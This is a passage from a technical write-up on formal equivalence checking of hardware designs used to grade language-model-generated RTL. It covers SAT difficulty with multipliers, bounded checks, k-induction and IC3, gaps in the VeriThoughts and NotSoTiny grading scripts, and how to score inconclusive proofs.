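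Long chains of XOR gates make the problem worse. Each bit of a sum is the XOR of several signals, and changing any one of them changes the result, so the solver can't determine an XOR's value until it has assigned every input. A proof about a long chain can require exponentially many clauses.

The difficulty appears even at modest sizes. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers couldn't prove the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers equal within 12 hours. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), the baseline solver solved none of four multiplier comparisons from a set in which 16-bit multipliers are common. *On Structure-Aware SAT Solving* (2026) tested Kissat, one of the strongest SAT solvers, on two versions of a multiplier built to have no matching internal signals. Kissat proved them equal in 1.4 seconds at 10 bits and 5.8 seconds at 11 bits, about four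 times as long for one extra bit.

Better search strategies may not solve this. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) proves that (xy)z = x(yz) has no short resolution proof for the usual multiplier circuits. For n-bit numbers, a proof needs at least 2^Ω((n/log n)^(1/4)) steps, where Ω means "at least a constant times". This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n, but its exponent grows so slowly that we can conclude little about 16-bit or 32-bit circuits.

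Resolution proofs can be impractical even when they aren't exponentially long. The best known upper bound on the length of a proof that xy = yx for n-bit numbers grows in proportion to n⁶ log n, and n⁶ is about a billion when n is 32. Liew adds that solvers don't find these proofs even with substantial guidance.

A grader may return an inconclusive verdict on a correct design when the candidate multiplies three numbers in a different order from the reference, or builds its own multiplier where the reference uses `*`.

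### Methods for arithmetic

Word-level solvers avoid the problem by keeping `x * y` as a single operation for as long as possible. Before translating anything into bits, the major ones put products into a standard order, so `(x * y) * z` and `x * (y * z)` become the same expression if both designs keep the same number of bits at each step. This works well for RTL that still writes the multiplication as an operator. If rewriting doesn't settle whether the designs are equal, these solvers translate the multiplication into gates, which brings back the original difficulty.

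Another option is to test small parts of the circuit on every possible input. Chen and colleagues built a sweeping program that estimates how much of the logic behind each pair of signals consists of XOR chains. It sends pairs with many XORs to an exhaustive simulator and the rest to a SAT solver. In one circuit of 12,499 gates, the SAT solver could not resolve ten pairs in an hour each, while the simulator took at most 132 seconds for each. The simulator failed on 16 other pairs, all with at least 36 inputs, and the SAT solver proved each in under a hundredth of a second.

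They tested the program on 50 pairs of equivalent industrial arithmetic circuits, with a limit of one hour per pair:

| Method | Pairs proved equal |
|---|---|
| SAT and exhaustive simulation combined | 45 |
| SAT solver alone | 26 |
| Standard SAT sweeping in ABC, an open-source tool | 25 |
| BDDs alone | 23 |

However, exhaustive simulation is practical only for a small number of input bits. It took about 4 minutes for 32 bits and would take about half a day for 40.

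Algebraic methods can handle much wider multipliers. They treat 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers, so x ∧ y becomes xy and ¬x becomes 1 − x. A half adder, which adds two bits a and b, shows why this helps. Its sum bit is s = a + b − 2ab and its carry is c = ab. The carry counts double, so the total is

s + 2c = (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b

The product ab cancels, so the checker can replace the gates with a simple sum. To check a complete multiplier, it starts with the number the output bits represent minus the product of the two inputs. It then substitutes the formula for each gate, working back from the outputs. If everything cancels, the circuit multiplies correctly.

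Some multipliers end with a fast adder whose formulas grow enormously before they cancel. Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026) describe two ways to avoid this in *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*. The tool AMulet2 replaces the fast adder with a simple one, uses SAT to prove that the two are equivalent, and then applies algebra to the new circuit. TalisMan2 keeps the original circuit, but guesses simple equations between its signals and proves each one by SAT.

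Both tools proved all 192 multipliers in a benchmark correct at 64 bits and produced proofs that Lean, a general-purpose proof checker, verified in under seven minutes each. Earlier versions of this approach checked the algebra and the SAT result separately, so an error in connecting the two could have gone unnoticed. The Lean theorem applies directly to the circuit in the input file, though someone still has to specify which inputs belong to which number.

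These proofs show that a circuit is a multiplier, but a candidate often combines multiplication with other logic, so the checker has to split the problem. *ReVEAL* (2025) identifies how a multiplier is built and then uses SAT to compare it with an already verified multiplier of the same type, so the two circuits share many more signals.

An engineer can also split a proof at a cut point, an internal signal that has the same value in both designs. After proving the signals equal, the checker treats the cut point as a free input and compares the logic after it. This can make the checker report a difference between equal designs. Suppose p = a ∧ b and q = a ∧ ¬b, and the reference outputs p ∨ q while the candidate outputs p ⊕ q. The designs are equal because p and q are never both 1. If the engineer cuts at p and q, the solver can set both to 1 and will report a difference.

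Feng and Abraham also recommend splitting by cases, for example by running one check with a mode input at 0 and another with it at 1. Each check may be much simpler, but splitting on n such inputs requires 2ⁿ checks.

### Using a language model to plan the proof

Choosing the cut points means finding signals that correspond in the two circuits. Zheng and colleagues call the use of language models in logic equivalence checking relatively immature and suggest this search as a possible direction. In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a language model this task but leave every proof to conventional tools.

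The system recovers readable RTL from a netlist, so the netlist is the reference and the model's RTL is the candidate. If a direct check is inconclusive, the model proposes intermediate expressions from the RTL, such as `a * b`, and uses simulation to look for matching signals in the netlist. It then divides the proof into tasks and assigns each to a SAT-based checker, a word-level solver or an algebraic checker, depending on the task.

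Suppose the model proposes that the netlist signal T equals the RTL expression B. A tool must first prove that T(x) = B(x) for every input x. The system then replaces both with a new free input t and proves that the remaining logic, F in the netlist and G in the RTL, satisfies F(x, t) = G(x, t) for all x and t. Together, the two results give F(x, T(x)) = G(x, B(x)), so the outputs are equal. A bad proposal wastes time but can't make a wrong design pass, because the system uses only relations that a tool has proved and requires the proofs to cover every output bit.

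Tang and colleagues tested the system on 30 combinational netlists from a 2022 design contest. The largest has 91,584 gates and 830 input bits, and adds up 13 products. For this netlist, the system built an intermediate circuit that kept most of the netlist but replaced the final addition with a simpler arrangement of adders. A SAT-based checker could prove the netlist equal to the intermediate circuit because they shared most of their structure. The system then used algebra to prove the intermediate circuit equal to the RTL.

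RTLREX recovered RTL for all 30 netlists and proved each result equivalent to its netlist. Fifteen of the proofs needed only a direct SAT-based check, 6 used algebra, and the other 9 needed a combination of methods. An earlier program, WolFEx, reported success on 26 of the same netlists, but it counts a check as successful if time runs out before it finds a counterexample. RTLREX reports such a result as unknown.

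The standard procedure, with fixed time limits, proved only 18 of the 30. The rest needed further procedures with limits chosen for each proof, so a grader running one script on every candidate would probably not yet succeed as often. The comparisons with other systems cover how they recover RTL, not how they plan proofs, so it is unclear how many of the difficult proofs needed a language model and how many a fixed set of rules could have planned.

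Grading may also be harder than recovery. In RTLREX, the model can revise its RTL when a check fails, but a grader has to judge the candidate as written. A candidate that uses a different algorithm may share few intermediate values with the reference, leaving even a good planner with few to use in the proof.

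## Proving that two designs with registers are equal

Sharma, Hasteer and Krishnaswamy point out that combinational tools need every register in one design to have a functionally identical register in the other. A candidate written from scratch may not meet this requirement. FormalEval, a grader that Zheng and colleagues describe, instead uses sequential equivalence checking to compare generated RTL with the reference.

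### The joint machine

These two modules both produce a pulse on every fourth clock cycle:

```verilog
// Reference: a 2-bit count
module pulse (input clk, output p);
  reg [1:0] c = 2'd0;
  always @(posedge clk) c <= c + 2'd1;
  assign p = (c == 2'd3);
endmodule

// Candidate: a rotating 4-bit register
module pulse (input clk, output p);
  reg [3:0] h = 4'b0001;
  always @(posedge clk) h <= {h[2:0], h[3]};
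  assign p = h[3];
endmodule
```

Neither module has a reset or any input besides the clock, so each starts from the value in its register declaration. The reference counts from 0 to 3. The candidate is one-hot, meaning exactly one of its bits is 1. The 1 moves one place at each clock tick. Both modules repeat after the four cycles in the table.

| Cycle | `c` in the reference | `h` in the candidate | Output of both |
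|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0001 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0010 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0100 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1000 | 1 |

A sequential checker combines the two designs into one joint machine and feeds both the same inputs. If the reference is in state r, the candidate is in state s and the input is x, the next tick takes the joint machine from (r, s) to (f(r, x), g(s, x)), where f and g are the designs' next-state functions. The reference outputs u(r, x) and the candidate outputs v(s, x). The checker determines whether any input sequence from the starting state (r₀, s₀) makes these outputs differ.

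The pulse generators have six register bits between them, so their joint machine has 2⁶ = 64 states. The outputs differ in 32 of these, but the machine can reach only the four states in the table. The outputs agree in all four, so the designs are equal.

Following the machine from state to state works when only four states are reachable. But if two designs each have 100 register bits, they have 2²⁰⁰ joint states. A checker usually can't list even the reachable ones, so it needs a way to reason about many states at once.

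### Designs without a known starting state

The definition above depends on the starting state. Most graders start from the state after a reset, because a specification normally defines what a design does from then on. But real registers often hold arbitrary values when the power comes on, and some designs have no single reset signal that sets them all.

In 1992 Carl Pixley proposed a definition of equivalence, set out in his patent *Apparatus and method for determining sequential hardware equivalence*, that doesn't need a designated starting state. Two states, one from each design, form an equivalent pair if the designs, starting from those states, produce the same outputs for every input sequence. A pair is alignable if some input sequence leads from it to an equivalent pair. The designs are equivalent if every pair is alignable.

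If the pulse generators had a reset input, a single tick with the reset at 1 would take all 64 joint states to `c` = 0 and `h` = 0001, which is an equivalent pair. Without one, a candidate that starts at 0010 stays one step ahead of the reference forever, since no input can correct it. Under Pixley's definition, the two designs therefore aren't equivalent. Even the reference isn't equivalent to a copy of itself, because one copy could start at 0 and the other at 1. In such a case, the method in the patent reports that one of the designs can't be reset.

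Pixley's definition also assumes that behavior before the designs are aligned doesn't matter, and that the rest of the chip will apply the right input sequence. In *Sequential optimization in the absence of global reset*, Singhal, Pixley and colleagues review a stricter condition called safe replaceability, which drops these assumptions. For every starting state of the new design and every input sequence, the old design must have a state from which it would give the same outputs.

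A grader has to compare the pulse generators from their declared starting values. Pixley's definition still helps in working out what a proof means when the tool ignores the starting state, as one of the Yosys commands below does.

### Bounded checks

A bounded check searches for a difference within a fixed number of cycles. The checker makes one copy of the joint machine's logic for each cycle and connects each copy's next state to the present state of the following copy. It sets the registers in the first copy to their starting values and leaves the inputs of every copy free. A SAT solver then looks for input values that make any pair of outputs differ, so one query covers every input sequence of that length.

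If the solver finds a difference and the set-up is right, the designs are different. If it finds none, they agree for the cycles checked but may differ later. For example, a module whose output is always 0 passes a three-cycle comparison with the reference but fails a four-cycle one.

Four cycles cover every reachable state of the two pulse generators, so a four-cycle check is a complete proof if we already know that no other states are reachable. For larger designs, the number of cycles needed is usually unknown. It can also be impractically high, as with a 32-bit timer that takes more than four billion ticks to wrap around.

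### k-induction

A proof by k-induction shows that the two designs' outputs agree in every cycle. In the base case, the checker proves that the outputs agree in the first k cycles from the starting state. In the induction step, it starts from any joint state, reachable or not, and proves that whenever the outputs agree for k cycles in a row, they also agree in the next one. The base case covers cycles 0 to k − 1, and applying the induction step repeatedly extends the proof to cycle k, then cycle k + 1, and so on.

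The base case for the pulse generators holds for every k. The induction step fails for small k because unreachable states can look correct for a while:

| k | Joint states from which k outputs in a row agree | States among these where the next output differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

The proof fails at k = 3 because of states such as `c` = 0 and `h` = 0000. Both designs output 0 for three cycles. On the fourth, the reference pulses and the candidate doesn't, because its register contains no 1 to rotate into place. The candidate can never be in this state, but the induction step doesn't exclude it.

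Each cycle brings another bit of `h` to the output. After four cycles, every bit has reached the output and only the four reachable states remain, so the step succeeds at k = 4. A one-hot register with 64 positions would need k = 64.

The induction step can fail even when two designs are equal, because the solver may start from a state the designs can never reach. A grader who treats this failure as a mismatch will reject correct designs. If the induction step fails and the base case finds no difference, the verdict is inconclusive.

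Increasing k doesn't always help. Suppose both pulse generators have an enable input that stops them while it is 0. Starting from `c` = 2 and `h` = 0000, the solver can keep the enable at 0 for any number of cycles, during which both outputs are 0. When it then sets the enable to 1, only the reference design produces a pulse. The step therefore fails for every k, even though the designs are equal.

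ZipCPU (2020) discusses the same problem in an exercise with two shift registers. Assuming that the enable input is 1 often enough made the proof possible in about 30 steps, but the result covers only inputs that satisfy this assumption. ZipCPU prefers to assert that the contents of the two shift registers agree, which reduces the proof to a cycle or two but requires access to the internal signals and an understanding of the design.

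A third option is to forbid the joint machine from returning to a state it has already visited. This is safe because a shortest path to a difference never visits the same state twice. The Yosys command `sat` adds such conditions in its induction mode, `-tempinduct`. A pause repeats the same joint state, so the solver can no longer use long pauses. The proof for the pulse generators with an enable input then succeeds again at a small k. The conditions help much less if the module also contains a 32-bit timer that never stops, because every cycle then produces a new joint state and the pause can last for billions of cycles.

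### Invariants and IC3

An invariant is a condition that holds in the starting state and that every tick preserves. For the pulse generators, the most useful one links the two registers:

h = 1 << c

Here `1 << c` is a 1 shifted left by `c` places, so the condition holds when the only 1 in `h` is at position `c`. It holds at the start, and a tick moves the 1 one place and adds 1 to `c`. Whenever it holds, the outputs are equal. With this invariant, k = 1 is enough. The invariant also removes the problem with the enable input, because a pause leaves both registers unchanged.

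Weaker conditions help less. If the checker is given only the condition that exactly one bit of `h` is 1, it still has to consider 16 joint states, and the proof needs k = 3. In 12 of those states, the 1 is in the wrong place, and the outputs can agree for at most two cycles in a row.

Checkers can find some invariants with a sequential form of SAT sweeping, which simulates both designs from the starting state, pairs the signals that match, and tries to prove all the pairs equal together by induction. In the reference, the logic that adds 1 to `c` may contain one gate that is 1 when `c` is 1 and another that is 1 when `c` is 2. These gates match `h[1]` and `h[2]`. Proving both pairs equal together with the outputs lowers the required k from 4 to 2.

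Finding an invariant is easiest when a program derived one design from the other. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) describes a checker for a converter that keeps the registers. The checker pairs registers by name and width, uses their equality as the invariant and attempts a single induction step. If the step fails, it searches the first eight cycles after reset for a difference. It reports "proved", "mismatch" or "bounded", and doesn't count a bounded result as a proof.

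IC3, also known as property-directed reachability (PDR), constructs an invariant automatically. It keeps a set of conditions for the states reachable within one tick, another for two ticks, and so on. If the solver finds a difference at `c` = 3 and `h` = 0000, IC3 looks for an earlier state that satisfies the current conditions and leads to that one. If it finds one, it continues backwards from there. Otherwise, it adds a condition that rules out the state with the difference.

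IC3 then tries to make the new condition rule out more states. The value of `c` doesn't matter here, so IC3 can require only that at least one bit of `h` is 1, which removes four joint states. When the conditions for some number of ticks also hold after one more tick, they form an invariant and the proof is complete. Nine short conditions are enough to express the full link between `c` and `h`. They are this one and two for each bit of `h`, such as "if `h[3]` is 1, the lower bit of `c` is 1".

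The invariant also lets a separate program check the result by confirming that the invariant holds at the start, that every tick preserves it and that it makes the outputs equal. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* contrasts this with `dprove`, an equivalence checker in the open-source tool ABC, which provides no such certificate. `dprove` first simplifies the joint machine by moving registers and restructuring logic. It then uses induction to prove pairs of signals equal, and passes any remaining problem to IC3 or a related method.

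Neither k-induction nor IC3 is always better. *CIll* (2026) describes a system that tries IC3 first, within a time limit, and then k-induction, because k-induction sometimes succeeds where IC3 fails. If both fail, the system shows a language model the states that made the induction fail and asks it for further conditions. The proof tools must prove each condition before the final proof can use it.

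Asking a model whether two designs are equal would be much less reliable. Zheng and colleagues report that DeepRTL2, a model trained to recognise equivalent RTL, was right 68.1% of the time.

*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* runs two sequential proofs at the end of each job. Together they took a median of 2 seconds and a maximum of 251 seconds, but the need for such proofs limits the size of design the system can handle.

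### What the VeriThoughts check covers

A grader may log success after any of these checks, so anyone reading the log needs to know which one ran. Feng and Abraham warn that false "equivalent" verdicts have occurred on real designs and can lead to a costly remake of the chip. Misusing a tool can cause false verdicts as easily as a bug in the tool can.

The script that Yubeaton and colleagues used to label the VeriThoughts data runs a bounded check. Its last line calls the Yosys command `sat` with the option `-seq 50` to try to prove that the miter's output is always 0. Because the line omits `-tempinduct`, the command checks 50 steps and stops, according to the Yosys source code. If it finds no difference, it prints "SUCCESS", the same message it prints after a complete induction proof.

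In the source code of Yosys' `sat` command, only the `-tempinduct` options start a proof by temporal induction (another name for k-induction). The manual page could easily mislead a user, because according to it, passing `-seq` along with a condition to prove is enough to start one.

The 50 steps cover at most 25 clock ticks, because the script runs `clk2fflogic` first and each tick then takes at least two steps. In the model that Yosys builds, the clock's previous value starts at 1, so the earliest possible rising edges are at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on up to step 50.

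The following candidate for the pulse generator passes that check:

```verilog
module pulse (input clk, output p);
  reg [9:0] n = 10'd0;
  always @(posedge clk) n <= n + 10'd1;
  assign p = (n[1:0] == 2'd3) || (n == 10'd1000);
endmodule
```

The lowest two bits of `n` behave like the reference's count, so the outputs agree from cycle 0 to cycle 999. At cycle 1,000 the candidate produces an extra pulse. With `clk2fflogic`, the check would need 2,000 steps to reach that cycle.

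Nobody is likely to write this module by accident, but ordinary errors can appear just as late. If a 5-bit counter should wrap around after 31 and a candidate wraps after 29, the check ends with both counters at 25 and reports a match. It would also miss any error after the first bit in a serial port that takes more than 25 cycles to reach the second.

The VeriThoughts check is a complete proof for combinational designs, because their outputs don't depend on earlier inputs. For designs with registers, a "matching" label means the outputs agreed for 25 ticks from the starting state. Most of the matching designs are short, and the expert who audited 50 of them found no errors, so probably few of the labels are wrong. The 25-tick limit will matter more for graders who reuse the script on larger modules.

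### What the NotSoTiny check covers

Ghorab and colleagues describe the NotSoTiny check as induction with a base case. According to their paper, the script verifies that both designs produce identical outputs from their reset states, proves that agreement in one cycle implies agreement in the next, and repeats this for 30 cycles. They say the script uses the Yosys command `equiv_induct` for this part.

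Yosys' *equiv_induct* command doesn't prove the base case on its own. It proves that two circuits won't diverge after their outputs have agreed for a given number of cycles, which its manual page calls a "weak definition of 'equivalence'". The page recommends adding simulation to give some confidence that the outputs do agree for that long after a reset.

A developer's note in the Yosys test files, *Use sat -tempinduct and comments for why equiv_opt not sufficient*, describes `equiv_induct` as covering only the induction half of the proof, without the base case. The developer used `sat -tempinduct` for that test instead.

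The step labelled "base case" in the Yosys source code ignores the starting values of the registers. The solver only has to find some joint state from which the outputs agree for k cycles. The command then tries the induction step, beginning at k = 1 and stopping as soon as a step succeeds. A setting of 30 therefore means that the command will try induction up to k = 30, not that it has checked 30 cycles from the starting state.

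A one-character change to the starting value of the one-hot counter is enough to expose the gap:

```verilog
reg [3:0] h = 4'b0010;   // should be 4'b0001
```

This candidate pulses at cycles 2, 6 and 10, while the reference pulses at cycles 3, 7 and 11, so their outputs differ in half of all cycles. The induction step does not use the starting value, so it still succeeds at k = 4. The solver also finds a run in which the outputs agree, by starting from `c` = 0 and `h` = 0001, a state this pair of designs never reaches. The command therefore marks the outputs as proven equal.

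The result is technically correct under the weak definition. The two designs never diverge after four equal cycles, but only because in practice they never agree for more than two cycles in a row.

The induction step catches the late error that the VeriThoughts check misses. The solver can start the faulty 10-bit counter at 970, let the outputs agree for 30 cycles and reach the extra pulse in the next cycle, so the command cannot prove the designs equal. The table compares the methods. In its last row, the reference also has an enable input, and the proof allows repeated states.

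| Candidate | Bounded check, 25 ticks | Induction step alone, k up to 30 | Base case and step, k up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one-hot counter | Pass | Pass | Proof |
| One-hot counter started one position off | Difference at cycle 2 | Pass | Counterexample |
| Counter with an extra pulse at cycle 1,000 | Pass | No proof | Inconclusive |
| Correct one-hot counter with an enable input | Pass | No proof | Inconclusive |

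The missing base case matters less for a design with a proper reset. If `equiv_induct` succeeds, it has found at least one run with k equal outputs, and the induction step guarantees that the outputs stay equal after that run for all further inputs. Those inputs can include a reset, so if the reset takes both designs from any state to their correct starting states, the outputs must also be equal from there. In Pixley's terms, one equivalent pair of states and a reset that works from every state are enough to show that the designs are equal after reset.

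A candidate with a wrong reset value would therefore normally fail if the script leaves the reset input free. The gap remains for modules that depend on declared starting values, registers that the reset doesn't set, and scripts that hold the reset inactive. Tiny Tapeout projects are real chips, which generally need a reset, but a NotSoTiny task may require only a small inner module without a reset.

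A limit of 30 cycles makes the grader too strict, because it leaves correct designs unproved if they need a longer induction. Ghorab and colleagues mention a different weakness, that errors might go undetected if they take more than 30 cycles to appear. That is true of a bounded check, but a successful induction covers any number of cycles.

The paper doesn't print the script, so it is unclear whether the team added a separate check from the reset state. It is also unclear how the paper's miter, a circuit that reduces all the comparisons to one signal, fits with `equiv_induct`, which works on a set of individually paired signals. The team's evaluation framework, HPAI-BSC's *TuRTLe* (2025), has included NotSoTiny since February 2026 and lists Yosys as its equivalence tool. Checking the exact commands there and testing them on the misplaced one-hot counter would settle both points.

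The audit should also look at asynchronous resets. The source code shows `equiv_induct` skipping registers that have them, with only a warning, unless the script has converted those registers first. According to the Yosys change history, a missing model became an error by default in February 2026, after the NotSoTiny paper appeared. If the script didn't convert these registers, the solver could give them any value, and even a module compared with itself would fail. This might explain some of the modules that NotSoTiny's self-check removed.

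Other scripts follow the same pattern. foss-fpga-tools distributes one that pairs the signals of two designs, runs a short combinational proof, runs `equiv_induct` with a limit of 10 steps, and then requires every pair to be proven. It does not check the designs from the starting state.

A grader can fix this by also running a bounded check from the real starting state for at least as many cycles as the induction used, and accepting a candidate only if both the check and the induction succeed. For `equiv_induct` with a limit of 30, a 30-cycle bounded check always suffices. `sat -tempinduct` does both in one command. If a design has a single clock and its reset changes only with that clock, the grader can also avoid `clk2fflogic`, so that each step of the proof covers a full cycle.

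### Designs that are right but one cycle later

All of these methods compare outputs in the same cycle. Engineers often add a register at an output so that the circuit can run at a higher clock speed, which delays the result by a cycle:

```verilog
reg q = 1'b0;
always @(posedge clk) q <= (c == 2'd3);
assign p = q;
```

With this change, the pulse generator pulses at cycles 4, 8 and 12 instead of 3, 7 and 11. A plain check reports a difference at cycle 3. Whether the design is wrong depends on the specification, which may set the exact cycles or only the interval between pulses.

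If the delay is acceptable, the grader can add a matching register to the reference's output and compare the two as usual. For a delay of L cycles, the condition to prove is

v(t + L) = u(t)

where u(t) is the reference's output in cycle t and v(t + L) is the candidate's output L cycles later. The designs may also differ in how they receive their inputs. Design And Reuse's *equivalency checking verifies sequential changes* gives the example of two circuits that average four numbers. One receives all four at once, and the other receives one per cycle. The first circuit's output in cycle N corresponds to the second's in cycle 4N + 1, so the result from cycle 10 appears in cycle 41. The tool needs this mapping for the inputs as well as the outputs.

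The checker in *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* can also compare a C++ function, which has no clock, with a pipeline, a circuit that processes data in stages. The user gives the delay L, and the tool proves that each output equals the function of the inputs from L cycles earlier. The proof starts from an arbitrary state with the resets inactive, which works for a simple pipeline because its initial contents have left after L cycles. It wouldn't work for a running total, whose value depends on every earlier input.

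Some designs, such as a divider whose speed depends on its inputs, have no fixed delay. For these, the tool must compare transactions, each consisting of a request and its result. It stores the faster design's results until the slower one signals that its own are ready, then compares them in order. The check also needs a maximum waiting time. Otherwise a candidate that never finishes a division would pass, because it would never produce a result to compare.

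Delays can also change when inputs arrive. If another circuit waits for a result before it sends the next request, a slower candidate will receive that request later than the reference does. Feeding both designs the same inputs in the same cycle would then test the candidate on inputs it would never receive in use, so the tool has to deliver each request to each design when that design is ready for it.

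The grader should take the permitted delay from the specification and not let the tool search for one that works. Suppose the tool could choose any delay and ignore the outputs during that delay. The one-hot counter that starts one position off pulses at cycles 2, 6 and 10. Delaying the reference by three cycles moves its pulses to cycles 6, 10 and 14, and the tool ignores cycles 0 to 2. The outputs then agree in every remaining cycle, so the faulty counter passes.

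## Turning verdicts into scores

The checks produce a list of verdicts for each language model. Scoring a model by its share of "equal" verdicts can undercount its correct candidates, because a "different" verdict can come from a fault outside the candidate, and an unfinished proof doesn't show whether the candidate is right.

### Replaying a counterexample

Anyone can check a counterexample by running it. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes the usual format, a sequence of time steps with the input values at each one. The first step also gives a value for every register that has no defined starting value. To replay it, the grader loads the register values into both designs in an ordinary simulator, applies the inputs and compares the outputs. Without the register values, the simulator would start those registers at X (unknown), and the difference might not show in the outputs.

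If the outputs differ in the simulator too, the grader has to read the specification. Take the two decade counters from earlier, which differ when a reset arrives while `en` is 0: the reference resets and the candidate doesn't. The cause depends on what the specification requires:

| Specification | Cause | What the grader should do |
|---|---|---|
| The reset works even when `en` is 0 | Design error | Count the candidate as wrong |
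| The reset works only when `en` is 1 | Error in the reference | Correct the reference and check every candidate again |
| Nothing about priority | Gap in the specification | Correct the specification and have every model write the design again |
| `en` is always 1 during a reset | Set-up error | Add the missing assumption and rerun the check |

If the outputs agree in the simulator, the fault is probably in the set-up or the tool. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* ran its checker on 1,188 converted modules that had already matched their originals in random simulation. Forty-five failed, but none had a real functional difference. The solver gave no answer for 27, nine used code the checker couldn't read, and six had no outputs to compare. The other three were false differences caused by a wrong constraint on the starting state.

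Simulators have bugs too. The same project found two in Verilator, one of which lets a write outside a vector's range change a bit inside it. Another simulator, Icarus Verilog, gave the right result.

Reading every counterexample takes time, so it makes sense to start with tasks where several models fail on the same input, because those tasks are more likely to be flawed.

### What to record with an "equal" verdict

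An "equal" verdict can mean that the tool proved the designs equivalent at every clock cycle, or only that it found no difference within 25 cycles. The log should therefore record the method, the bound, the starting state, the parameter values, and the assumptions about inputs and unknown (X) values. It should also include the exact commands and the versions of the tool and its solver.

The checker for converted modules returns exit code 0 for a proof and 2 for a bounded result, so a script that accepts only 0 avoids the common mistake of counting bounded results as proofs. Of the 1,188 modules, the checker proved 600 and reached only a bounded result on 129. Counting both as proofs would have raised the total to 729.

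Versions matter because solvers sometimes give wrong answers. Philipp (2026) found in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that Bitwuzla 0.9.1, a solver that some equivalence checkers use, could report that a formula had no solution when it had one. In an equivalence check, that answer means the two designs are equivalent. The bug affects only formulas that name intermediate terms in an unusual way, and version 0.10.0 fixes it. A grader who has logged the version can find the verdicts that may be affected and rerun those checks.

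### Scoring unfinished proofs

Suppose a grader checks 100 candidates, one for each task. The tool proves 60 equal, finds a difference in 25 and runs out of time on 15. If the finished verdicts are right, the share of correct candidates is between 60% and 75%. The grader could count the unfinished cases as failures or leave them out. That choice can change which model comes first:

| | Model A | Model B |
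|---|---|---|
| Proved equal | 60 | 64 |
| Different | 25 | 34 |
| Unfinished | 15 | 2 |
| Score with unfinished cases as failures | 60% | 64% |
| Score without unfinished cases | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| Possible range | 60–75% | 64–66% |

Leaving out unfinished candidates gives the right score only if they are correct as often as finished ones. That is unlikely. Unfinished cases tend to involve multipliers, large memories and long counters, and models may make more mistakes on such tasks. But correct designs are also more likely to remain unfinished, because a solver has to rule out failure on every input to accept a correct design and needs only one failing input to reject a wrong one. The grader usually can't tell which effect is stronger.

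Equivalence checkers can time out on correct designs. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues gave a commercial checker 1,029 randomly generated C programs, each paired with a circuit that output the program's known result. With a five-minute limit, the checker timed out on 239 of them (23%). In a second run with a 30-minute limit, it failed to finish 44 of 193 (also 23%). Software verification has the same problem. *Quokka* (2025) describes a solver that timed out on a true and trivially provable statement that two variables were equal.

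Counting unfinished cases as failures is the cautious choice, since it never gives credit to a wrong design. *GRADE-RTL* (Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for nine models on ten designs, and treats tool errors the same way. Within three rounds of corrections, 17 of the 90 model-design pairs passed every stage, and only four stopped at the equivalence check. Even if all four were correct designs that timed out, the pass rate would rise only from 19% to 23%. Most of the other failures happened earlier, for reasons such as wrong ports or missing logic.

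The rule has a larger effect when more candidates reach the equivalence check. It can also give one model a higher score than an equally accurate one because its code is closer in style to the reference. For example, if the reference uses `*`, the check may never finish on a correct candidate that builds its own multiplier. Small changes can matter too. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* gives an example in which a synthesis tool moves registers across logic and then rewrites two gates. A standard preparation step would have made the two circuits identical, but after the rewrite it can no longer line up the registers, even though the circuits are still equivalent.

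In SpecLoop, Chang and colleagues test a description by rebuilding the design from it. If the result is still inconclusive after the rebuild, they blame the description and ask for a new one. This is reasonable when vague wording has led to a strange design, but clearer wording won't make it easier to prove that two multipliers are equivalent.

The third option is to simulate the unfinished candidates. If 12 of the 15 pass a testbench, the grader could report 72%, but that figure combines 60 proofs with 12 weaker results. How much weaker they are depends on where the designs came from. An ordinary program produced the converted modules, and the formal check found no real difference in any that had passed simulation. But the *ChipArc* study found many errors that simulation had missed in AI-written designs.

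The clearest report gives the proved share as the score, the upper limit beside it, and the simulation results for unfinished cases separately. A grader who reports pass@k can calculate it twice, first counting only the proved candidates as correct and then counting the unfinished ones too. If two models' ranges overlap, as in the table, the results don't show which model is better.

### Partial credit for matching parts

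A pass-or-fail score treats a nearly correct design like an empty one. For NotSoTiny, Ghorab and colleagues therefore add a measure called partition coverage. Yosys divides each design into pieces of logic, or partitions, and the score is the share of them that it proves equal:

partition coverage = 100% × (partitions proved equal) / (all partitions)

If a design has three partitions and the candidate gets two right, its coverage is 67%. The averages are far higher than the pass rates:

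| Model | Proved equivalent (%) | Average partition coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | 23.4 | 66.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.9 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.7 | 59.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 19.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 14.7 | 43.0 |

If designs that don't compile count as zero, the Qwen3-Coder designs that compiled but failed the full check still had an average coverage of about 68%. It would be wrong to conclude that these designs were two-thirds finished. Consider a counter that should run from 0 to 31:

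```verilog
// Reference
always @(posedge clk) n <= n + 5'd1;

// Candidate
always @(posedge clk) n <= {2'b00, n[2:0] + 3'd1};
```

The candidate counts from 0 to 7 and starts again. Its lowest three bits always match the reference, and its top two are stuck at 0. If each output bit is a partition, the candidate scores 60%, but it is useless to anyone who needs to count to 31. An otherwise perfect counter with its reset inverted could score 0%, although changing one character would repair it. Partition coverage therefore doesn't measure how useful a design is or how much work it still needs.

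A partial score can help show where a model goes wrong if the grader looks at the individual partitions and ignores output bits that never change. Partitions that are correct but unproved also lower the score, so unfinished proofs remain a problem.

### Partial credit for properties

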